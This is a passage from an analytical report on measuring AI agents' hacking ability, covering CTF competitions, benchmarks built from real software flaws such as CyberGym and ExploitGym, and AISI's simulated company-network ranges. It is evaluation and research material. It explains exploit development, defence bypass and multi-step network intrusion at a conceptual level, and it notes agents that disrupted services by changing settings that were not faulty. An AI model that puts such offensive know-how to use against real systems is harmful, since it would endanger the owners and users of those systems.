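Teams that attempted challenges but solved none also widen the gap. Among teams with at least one solve, the solve rates are 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Counting the teams without a solve as zeros lowers the rates to about 20% and 7%, which raises the ratio to 2.7. The remaining difference from 3.2 presumably comes from the averaging method.

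The advantage shrank among stronger teams, from 2.84 in the top quarter to 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%. The last figure is based on few AI teams, about six compared with 48 human teams if Hack The Box ranked the two sides separately.

The ratio was 2.40 on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Three challenges were not solved by any AI team. By subject, the ratio ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. Hack The Box describes coding and reverse engineering as close to parity among elite teams, but it gives ratios of 2.09 and 2.17 for them, which would mean that AI teams solved about twice as much.

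Accounts differ on whether AI teams were faster than human teams. Hack The Box compared median solve times and found AI teams 43% faster overall and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as slightly slower on average. Both could be right if a few very slow AI solves raised the mean without moving the median.

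### Why NeuroGrid doesn't measure the effect of AI

Teams in NeuroGrid chose whether to compete on the AI or the human side, although Hack The Box calls the event a controlled comparison. People who build a hacking agent and connect it to a competition platform probably know more about security than a typical entrant, and might have beaten the average human team without any AI. The human field probably also included many beginners who looked at one challenge and left. Both differences would raise the ratio. Comparing only the best teams reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the top 5% of a small, specialised field may differ from the top 5% of a large, open one.

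The AI teams also included people. Hack The Box required human oversight, and entrants used it differently. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) is one entrant's account of supervising agents without solving anything by hand. The entrant launched the agents, noticed when they stopped and encouraged them to try something new when they gave up. Deciding that a challenge deserves another attempt still helps, and many runs in earlier tests on NYU CTF Bench failed because the models quit. Other entrants could have done much more. The results therefore reflect people and agents working together, and don't show how much each contributed.

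CAI won the AI side of the competition and its $50,000 prize. Its makers report that it captured 41 of the 45 flags, which were spread across 36 challenges, and that it solved 15 challenges in the first hour.

Hack The Box sells training, and its report recommends that companies retrain their staff to work with AI. This doesn't make its data wrong, but the report's cover leads with the 3.2 ratio and describes the smaller ratio as a 70% improvement.

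### The Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Hack The Box also runs a yearly competition for companies' security teams, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. In 2026, teams could register accounts for their agents, and 17 of the top 25 teams did. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 agent accounts across 54 teams. The agents held 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

Only 46 of the 93 accounts were active, so some of the 17 leading teams may have had an agent that did nothing. But a person who finds a flag with a chatbot's help can submit it from an ordinary account, so the 4.2% could be far below the share of flags that AI helped to find.

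The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start of the competition in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Four-fifths of this drop came between 2024 and 2025. The times also depend on the order in which teams worked, because they are measured from the start of the event rather than from when a team opened the challenge. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose mainly in the second year, from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026.

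Hack The Box suggests that AI is a leading cause of the faster solves, along with better preparation, reusable tools and familiarity with the platform. It cautions that the challenges and the competitors changed too, and that its data can't separate these causes. It told ITPro that the findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better" (*Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, 2026). *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) makes the same point about the leaderboard, because the teams that brought agents were often the ones that least needed help.

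### Agents alongside a campus competition

Researchers can control the AI side of the comparison by running the agents themselves. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues ran four agents, each with three Claude models, at a 24-hour university competition with 95 participants and 17 new challenges. Each agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with budgets of $3, $5 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

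The best combination, a commercial security agent with Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It cost about $95 and took roughly four hours of running time. With the same model, the coding assistant Claude Code solved 11 challenges, the NYU agent 7 and the Cybench agent 3. The NYU and Cybench agents had fixed or unfamiliar tools, while the better agents could install whatever they needed.

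Forty-one of the participants had joined the study and could use an assistant with the same Claude models, though they had to direct it themselves. Many of the people the agent beat therefore had AI help, so the human teams weren't a baseline for unaided human performance either.

The agent's developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional guidance. It solved two more, which added 800 points and would have moved it from second place to first, with 5,700. In one of the two, the target program needed a graphical display, which the agent's environment lacked, and the agent had used up its budget trying to run it. A person told the agent to study the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The human teams had no second session, so the first place isn't a fair ranking.

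### Defending while attacking

In an attack-defence contest, unlike a jeopardy contest, an agent has opponents. A team that finds a flaw in its own services has to repair it and exploit the same flaw in the other teams' services before they repair it. This tests whether an agent can divide its effort, repair a flaw without breaking something else, and cope with a target that changes during the attack.

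*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 attack-and-defence matches between teams of CAI agents on Hack The Box. Each team had one machine to protect and two agents, one for attack and one for defence. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes. Each had two teams, so there were 46 results for each measure.

| What the agents achieved | Teams | Share |
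|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Did both and let no attacker in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

Defence looks much easier than attack only when a repair does not also have to leave the service working. More than half of the teams that repaired a flaw lost some availability, often because the agent changed settings that were not faulty. Captured flags decided only three of the 11 matches with a winner. A jeopardy challenge would not have revealed that agents' repairs can disrupt a service, which matters to any company considering letting an agent repair its systems.

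Balassone and colleagues have too little evidence for their claim to refute the view that AI favours attackers. The difference between the agents' success rates at breaking in (28.3%) and at repairing without disruption (23.9%) was not statistically significant, but with so few results the study could have missed a substantial difference in either direction. The true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 43% for breaking in and from 14% to 38% for repairing. Fifteen minutes is also very short for an attack with several steps, and people had to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools.

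Anthropic's other two entries were in regional rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect a network while professionals attack it. Claude came 10th of 28 in the qualifier, where the attackers went easier on it than on the students, and 6th of 9 in the regional final, where it had no physical devices such as security cameras to protect. It failed completely on one server, which played an animation of an aquarium to anyone who logged on. The drawings of fish filled Claude's memory until it lost track of its task.

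### Rankings from vendors

Companies that sell agents tend to publish their best ranks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list both the highest and final ranks of the agent CAI in each of its five competitions in 2025. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was 22nd after three hours and finished 859th of 8,129 teams. At an industrial-systems contest run by the security company Dragos, it was first after seven hours and finished sixth.

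CAI's makers attribute its drops in rank to planned pauses. That explains the drop at Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI ran for only three hours, but not all of the drop at Dragos, where it scored no points between hour 20.3 and the pause at hour 24. At a third event, it solved 44 challenges in the first eight and a half hours and only 14 in the rest of its run. An early rank mostly shows how fast an agent collects the easier points, as Claude did at Airbnb.

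In March 2026, the start-up Tenzai said its agent ranked in the top 1% across six hacking platforms, ahead of more than 125,000 people (SecurityBrief UK, *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs*, 2026). Tenzai chose the platforms, and most are permanent practice sites rather than live competitions, so the agent faced no common deadline and some solutions were probably public. Tenzai says write-ups were restricted for some of the challenges, which reduces contamination but doesn't rule it out. Many users of a practice site solve a few puzzles and leave, which makes the top 1% easier to reach than it would be among teams competing for a prize. The claim suggests that the agent is good at web challenges and at combining several flaws, but it is weak evidence that the agent outperforms 99% of professionals.

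### The top events of 2026

In July 2026, an AI entrant reached the finals of Codegate, a leading South Korean competition, for the first time. It came 18th in the general division, which *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) attributes to weaker strategy and judgement on complex problems.

DEF CON restricted and penalised solving by AI alone in its May qualifier but allowed unlimited use of AI in the August finals, according to 이 in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. The qualifier had 686 teams and the finals had 12. Every finalist was free to use both people and agents, so the final ranking can't show how the two compare. The teams also vary a great deal. Georgia Tech describes one finalist, Blue Water, as a merger of six groups.

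CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how people and AI agents divide the work in a qualifier. It describes a Brazilian team of about 73 people that declared its AI use as human-led and came 28th. On a radio challenge, an agent found a tidy but wrong pattern in the signal, and other agents then tried many combinations without success. On another challenge, players copied data from photographs by hand, and one noticed that a checksum could reveal the missing part. An agent worked out the date they needed to finish the calculation.

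Teams that combined people and agents also won smaller contests. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a vehicle-security company, announced that its staff and several agents had won DEF CON's car-hacking contest against a field of 83 teams, solving every challenge in half the available time.

### How competitions have changed

Several organisers and players think agents have broken the open jeopardy format. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026) reports that friends almost all agreed nobody could place well in one leading qualifier without letting AI solve some of the challenges. In *The CTF scene is dead*, Kabir (2026), a former member of a top international team, argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly.

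In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) argues that because a jeopardy challenge is either solved or not, once agents can solve most of them, the remaining differences between teams come from luck and from how many tokens they can afford. Debono's company, OtterSec, has committed $100,000 to new formats, preferably ones that score teams against each other. In one trial, teams reverse-engineered a shooting game and wrote programs to play it against their rivals. Debono doesn't consider attack-defence contests a complete solution, because the result can depend more on preparation and automated copying of rivals' exploits than on who finds the flaws.

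Other organisers have tried to keep agents out. BYUCTF's *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* describes an event that banned AI completely, and reports that its use was often hard to prove. According to LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, a ban can't be fully enforced while players use their own machines, because they could run a model locally. EPFL hosted LakeCTF's 2026 final in person, with ten teams under a strict ban. UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* instead gives teams a separate category, because agents that solve the easy and medium challenges can spoil the event for beginners.

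Not everyone objects to AI in these competitions. *CTFs and AI*, by cryptax, reports that in feedback from Ph0wn, another 2026 event, 80% of players held no grudge against AI. OWASP's *The Fine Print*, the rules of a web-security contest at DEF CON, encourages players to use AI.

This change means that evaluators are losing the human baseline in open events. An agent's rank now partly reflects how it compares with people who also use agents, so two equally capable agents could place very differently in 2025 and 2026. Supervised events that ban AI help can still show what unaided people achieve, and researchers could run agents separately on the same challenges, as Tang and colleagues did. In AI Village's *HalCTF*, held at DEF CON in August 2026, each agent worked without people for a fixed period and sent its requests to a central model service. This makes it easier to compare scaffolds but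 provides no human score for comparison.

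## Tests built from real software flaws

A CTF solver knows that the challenge can be solved and usually has a hint about where to look, such as the challenge's title. Real software may have dozens of exploitable flaws or none, and it comes without such hints. An agent's CTF record could therefore partly reflect skill at guessing what the challenge's designer had in mind.

Researchers have tried to meet this objection by building tests from flaws that people found in real software and later repaired. The agent gets the unrepaired version of the program, which is usually far larger than a CTF target. Nearly all of these tests still use programs with a known flaw, so the agent can assume there is something to find.

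### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Breaking into a program takes two skills, discovery, which means finding a vulnerability, and exploit development, which means turning it into a way to gain access or control. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a file name but never checks the name's length. Someone who notices the missing check has discovered a vulnerability and can confirm it by entering a very long name, which will probably crash the program. An input that confirms a flaw this way is a proof of concept. An exploit takes much more work, because the extra bytes have to make the program run the attacker's instructions instead of crashing.

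An agent's score depends heavily on how much help researchers give it in finding the flaws. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when it had descriptions of them, but only 7% without. The four main tests built from real flaws give the agent different amounts of help and set different goals. Two use V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser.

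| Test | Targets | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications | The target's address and a goal, sometimes more | Any one of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files | Memory defences not relevant |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | Source code and a short description of the flaw | A crash in the old version but not in the repaired one | None to beat |
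| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | Source code, a description and the repair | Up to 16 capabilities, ending with running code | On |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running code with forbidden privileges, using that flaw | Off by default |

CVE-Bench is named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that agents exploited up to 13% of the vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench in the first tests. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, object that the benchmark gives agents too much information. In some tasks, the instructions even specify where to upload a file and in what format. OpenAI used a harder version of 34 of the benchmark's applications,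 without descriptions or source code.

### CyberGym and its ceiling

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs until something breaks. The agent reads a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and has to write an input that triggers it, but it doesn't have to write an exploit. The input must crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one, which is meant to show that the agent hit the right flaw.

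At the launch in June 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the flaws. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 when it could reason at length, but only 7.7% with minimal reasoning. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

A perfect score is probably out of reach. The CyberGym team used GPT-4.1 to discard flaws with vague descriptions, but a manual check of 300 found that its judgement was about 96% precise, so some vague ones remain. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), estimates that they make up about 5% of the set and treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects that the real maximum is lower still, because the prompt doesn't make it clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic found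 that leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. If that includes Mythos Preview, about 12 of the 17 percentage points it missed came from crashing the program through a flaw other than the one described.

In the original tests, 759 of the agents' inputs also crashed the repaired versions, and 35 of these still crashed the latest versions. Wang, Shi and colleagues traced those 35 to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also found 18 cases in which the developers' original repair was incomplete.

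Models may have seen old flaws in their training data, so CyberGym compared success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. None of the four models tested showed a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence against contamination for at least GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, with only eight successes in the later group. The comparison also predates the models that now score above 80%.

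### Discovery without a description

GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 9.4% of CyberGym's programs when it had a description of the flaw, and in 3.5% when it had none. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this harder task. The agent gets an old version of a program and has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it without breaking the program's other functions. The median program has more than 600,000 lines of code.

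GPT-5.4 managed this for some flaw in 65.9% of the 920 tasks, but for the intended flaw in only 22.2%. It was much better at fixing the flaws than at finding them, repairing 87.1% when given the triggering input and the crash report.

The 22.2% probably understates how well GPT-5.4 finds flaws, because an agent could stop at the first one, and large programs often have several. The 65.9% doesn't measure how many others it missed. Both figures also depend on the budget of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Removing the spending limit for Claude Opus 4.6 raised its success on any flaw from 37.9% to 62.6%. Even without that limit, it found and repaired the intended flaw in only 26.2% of tasks, whereas it scored 74% on CyberGym when given descriptions of the flaws. The tasks aren't identical, but most of the gap is probably due to the missing descriptions.

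Wang, Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects, with no guarantee that any contained a flaw. It produced 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, so at least 375 of the projects (87%) yielded no crash. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent searching real software still has to decide when to give up, and a test with a guaranteed flaw doesn't measure that judgement. depthfirst, which sells security software, argues that tests should also count false alarms, since people have to spend time checking them.

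### From a crash to an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can exploit a flaw without having to discover it first. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. To prove that the exploit works, the agent has to retrieve a flag that only code with higher privileges can reach. A second agent then reads the log and checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

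In May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and none of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with 22 successes to 12.

The rule about the intended flaw makes a large difference to the scores. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, so they were nearly level when any route counted. They often found a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. In a few cases, an agent decided that the intended flaw was useless and looked for another. The flag count is arguably the better guide to risk, because a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. The stricter count is more useful to a developer who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

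The stricter count may also slightly favour Mythos Preview. For that model, only a Claude-based agent checked which flaw each exploit had used. When people reviewed 28 exploits of unrelated flaws, they found that this agent had wrongly accepted two. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the order.

Some of the 898 flaws can't be exploited. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% probably allow an attacker to run code with the defences off. If the figure is 65%, or 584 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the exploitable flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 21%. Agents also get no credit for recognising that a flaw can't be exploited. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged a flaw to be unexploitable, and it exploited only seven. It was clearly wrong about some flaws, but that judgement would have been right for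 perhaps a third of the set, and useful to a developer deciding what to repair first.

### What defences change

Modern systems have defences that make exploits harder to write. One of the most common, address space layout randomisation, moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit can't rely on fixed addresses. ExploitGym turns such defences off by default. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues turned them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3.

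ExploitBench has the defences on from the start. To see how far an agent gets when it fails, Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 capabilities on five levels. An agent first has to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw. It then has to gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, which separates a web page's objects from the rest of the program. Next it has to reach memory outside the sandbox, and finally run its own code. Automatic checks use new random values each time, so an agent can't pass by copying a memory address from a published exploit.

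The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each level in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Reached memory outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
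| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would have scored the last four models at zero. The levels separate the three that could often get partway but stopped at the sandbox from Haiku 4.5, which could seldom trigger the flaw. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's command-line tool instead of the standard scaffold. Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, put that number at two flaws, and they count 21 for Mythos Preview by adding runs in which the scaffold prompted the model to keep going or wrap up.

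Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. This comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because Google requires the exploit to work on the version of V8 in use, while ExploitBench tests it on one fixed version. A successful exploit would give an attacker control of only about one browser tab, and taking over the computer would require further flaws.

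The same model can score very differently on the two tests. Mythos Preview ran code on 44% of ExploitBench's V8 flaws, but succeeded on only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws (9%) with defences on. ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, shows the agent how the developers repaired them, and counts the best of three attempts. ExploitGym includes flaws that may be harmless, withholds the repair, and allows one attempt. The 44% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of browser flaws that the model can exploit.

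Scores on ExploitBench have risen quickly. A blog post also titled *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities, or 62%, in May 2026. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* page lists 78% for Claude Fable 5, and Astra later got its perfect score. OpenAI suspects that memory of old flaws inflated Astra's result. Random addresses don't rule this out, because a model can still remember the method behind a published exploit. Astra's much lower score on newer flaws is consistent with this suspicion, but those flaws may also have been harder.

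### Epoch AI's index

The variety of tests and scoring methods makes it hard to say how far ahead one model is. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, into an index. Scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

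Some observers had thought the two models were about equal, partly because several early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because many of the tests were nearly saturated. If the highest possible score on a test is 95%, a model that scores 90% has failed five times as many of the solvable tasks as one that scores 94%, but a few vague task descriptions or unlucky runs could hide a gap of that size. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were much less saturated, so the difference became visible once both models had taken them.

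The index suggests that Mythos Preview leads, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The two intervals overlap, and much of the jump comes from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own test of financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although ExploitBench's designers checked the results. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models lacked, and its lead there nearly disappears if reaching the flag by any route counts as a success.

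Epoch AI is more cautious about discovery and found no unsaturated public test of it. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they had also begun to spend much more looking for them. CyberGym-E2E, published the same month, partly fills the gap in public tests, though its first results don't include Mythos Preview.

### Nineteen models and 300 servers

The tests described so far give the agent one program to attack. Luo and colleagues gave it only the network address of a server running several services, so it had to work out which one was vulnerable. An attempt succeeded if the agent opened a shell (a command line) on the target. The agent had three attempts per server, each limited to about 40 steps or 40 minutes, and needed only one success for the server to count as solved. They tested 19 models on 300 servers, and success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%.

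Half of the servers ran the vulnerable service alongside one secure service, and the other half ran it alongside three. The top figure of 69.3% is Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score on the simpler half. It scored 68.7% on the other half and 69% over all 300. The extra services made little difference to the other models either. The average was about 39% on the simpler servers and 36% on the rest.

The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers. A model that can exploit a flaw on one server can probably exploit it on most of the other nine, so the results are less precise than those of 300 independent tests. The best model exploited 21 of the 30 flaws. If each flaw counts as one test, the 95% interval for that model's success rate is roughly 52% to 83%.

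The agents also had Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, so they didn't have to write their own. They mainly needed to identify the software, pick the right exploit and configure it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview even exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, because Metasploit already included an exploit for it. This explains how Claude Opus 4.5 could break into about two-thirds of the servers even though its successor, Opus 4.6, exploited fewer than 2% of the flaws in ExploitGym.

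Matching known flaws with existing tools is a large part of ordinary penetration testing, so the study may resemble that job more than a test of browser exploits does. It probably understates what agents could do by the time it appeared in June 2026, since none of its models was newer than December 2025. But every server had a flaw, no defender tried to stop the agent, and the test ended once the agent got its first shell. A real intruder would usually have to gain higher privileges and move to other machines. Irregular released a test in June 2026 that scores some of these later steps, including whether an agent can reach a restricted network, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

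## Attacks on simulated company networks

A cyber range tests what an agent can do after it gets its first shell, the point where Luo and colleagues' test ended. The first machine seldom holds the valuable data, so the agent has to move through a simulated network of accounts, services and files to reach a distant goal.

### Why a chain is harder than its steps

In a simulated company network, an agent has to use what it finds on one machine to get into another. A password from a file server may open a database but not an administrator's computer, so the agent has to remember which credentials work where. It also has to decide whether to keep searching its current machine or move on, and to recognise a dead end before using up its budget there. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test of such attacks, reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have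 to put them in sequence or fix their own errors.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. To complete half its attacks, the agent would need to succeed at each step 97.9% of the time. At this level, small gains in reliability matter a great deal. Going from 96.3% to 98.4% per step doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

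In practice, a failed step seldom ends the attack, because the agent can try again. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tries and can retry each failed step once will pass each step 99.75% of the time and complete the attack 92% of the time. An agent that succeeds on only 70% of tries does about as well if it gets five tries at each step. More tries use more tokens, so the token budget can matter as much as the agent's skill.

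This second calculation still assumes that each try is independent of the others, which is often wrong. An agent that lacks the knowledge for a step will fail it however often it tries, so every run will stop there. Success at one step can also make success at the next more likely, for instance if both depend on understanding how Windows handles passwords. Evaluators therefore can't work out a completion rate from scores on separate challenges and have to run the whole attack.

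### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones, a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system. The Last Ones has about 20 machines split across four separate sections, or subnets. According to The Decoder, the agent starts with no login details and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database. The agent already has access to the network, so the range doesn't test breaking in from outside.

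AISI divides this attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them, longer than for any task in its time-horizon suite. This figure is rough, since AISI's original paper gave an estimate of 14 hours.

That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best run reached 22 steps, which is 69% of the total but corresponds to only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then thought an expert would need. The remaining steps must take longer on average, so a step count makes an unfinished attack look closer to completion than it is.

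The models did worse on Cooling Tower, which has seven steps. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none got past the third.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three completed runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower. AISI says it got stuck in the parts with ordinary office computing, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

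A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and later reported three of ten.

| Model | Completions of The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
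| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

Ten runs are too few to rank these models by completions alone. If two models each had a 45% chance of completing the range, their totals over ten runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer Mythos Preview is probably better than the first version, because it also completed Cooling Tower, but its true completion rate on The Last Ones might be anywhere from slightly higher than the first version's to several times as high.

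The intervals also account only for variation between repeated attempts at the same network, The Last Ones. Intervals for how often a model could take over small company networks of this kind would be even wider, because it is only one such network.

### What a larger budget buys

AISI found that progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget. This means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

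steps ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the models' progress by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 went from an average of 9.8 steps to about 16, a gain of about 6 steps, or an average of just under two for each doubling of the budget. The person running the agent needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only the money for more tokens.

A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the number of steps completed kept growing logarithmically with tokens, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 40 billion tokens, at a cost of more than $30,000, to average all 32 steps. That trend may not hold, and a single lucky run could succeed for much less. Still, Mythos Preview completed the range within 100 million tokens two months after the release of Opus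 4.6, so waiting for a better model would have been far cheaper.

Token budgets also affect whether evaluators see any completions. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions for Mythos Preview and might have concluded that it could not carry out a full attack.

To see whether 100 million tokens was enough, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined how fast progress was still rising at the end of the budget. They used results from five models with five runs each. Once the history of a run grew past a set length, the scaffold replaced earlier exchanges with a summary. The model learned whether it had completed the attack but got no signal about partial progress. For each model they calculated

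*g* = (*y*₁₀₀ − *y*₅₀) / log₁₀(2)

where *y*₁₀₀ and *y*₅₀ are the average percentages of steps completed at 100 million and 50 million tokens. A model that went from 15 steps to 16 over that interval would have gained 3.1 percentage points, which is a rate of about 10 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treated a model as having levelled off if the rate was below 1 point, or about a third of a step per tenfold increase.

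Three of the five models were still improving by this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it reached steps it couldn't do, and so had Mythos Preview, probably because it had already completed most of the range. AISI had earlier found that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues used the newer version. With only five runs per model, one late success could also change whether a curve seems flat.

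### Cheaper models and the end of The Last Ones

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also made progress on the range. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that it's impossible to tell from the record of steps whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

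DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on average than Sonnet 4.5, but a run of 100 million tokens costs only about $1.19, so an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.6. Some of those runs might succeed by luck if the model's failures come from losing track of the plan, but all of them will fail if it doesn't know how to do one of the steps.

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. TechInformed reports that it completed the range once in ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 2% to 40%, but it shows that a model anyone can now download can complete the attack.

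The Decoder reports that by then, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 on average came close to completing the whole range. The Last Ones was therefore approaching saturation about three months after a model first completed it.

### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

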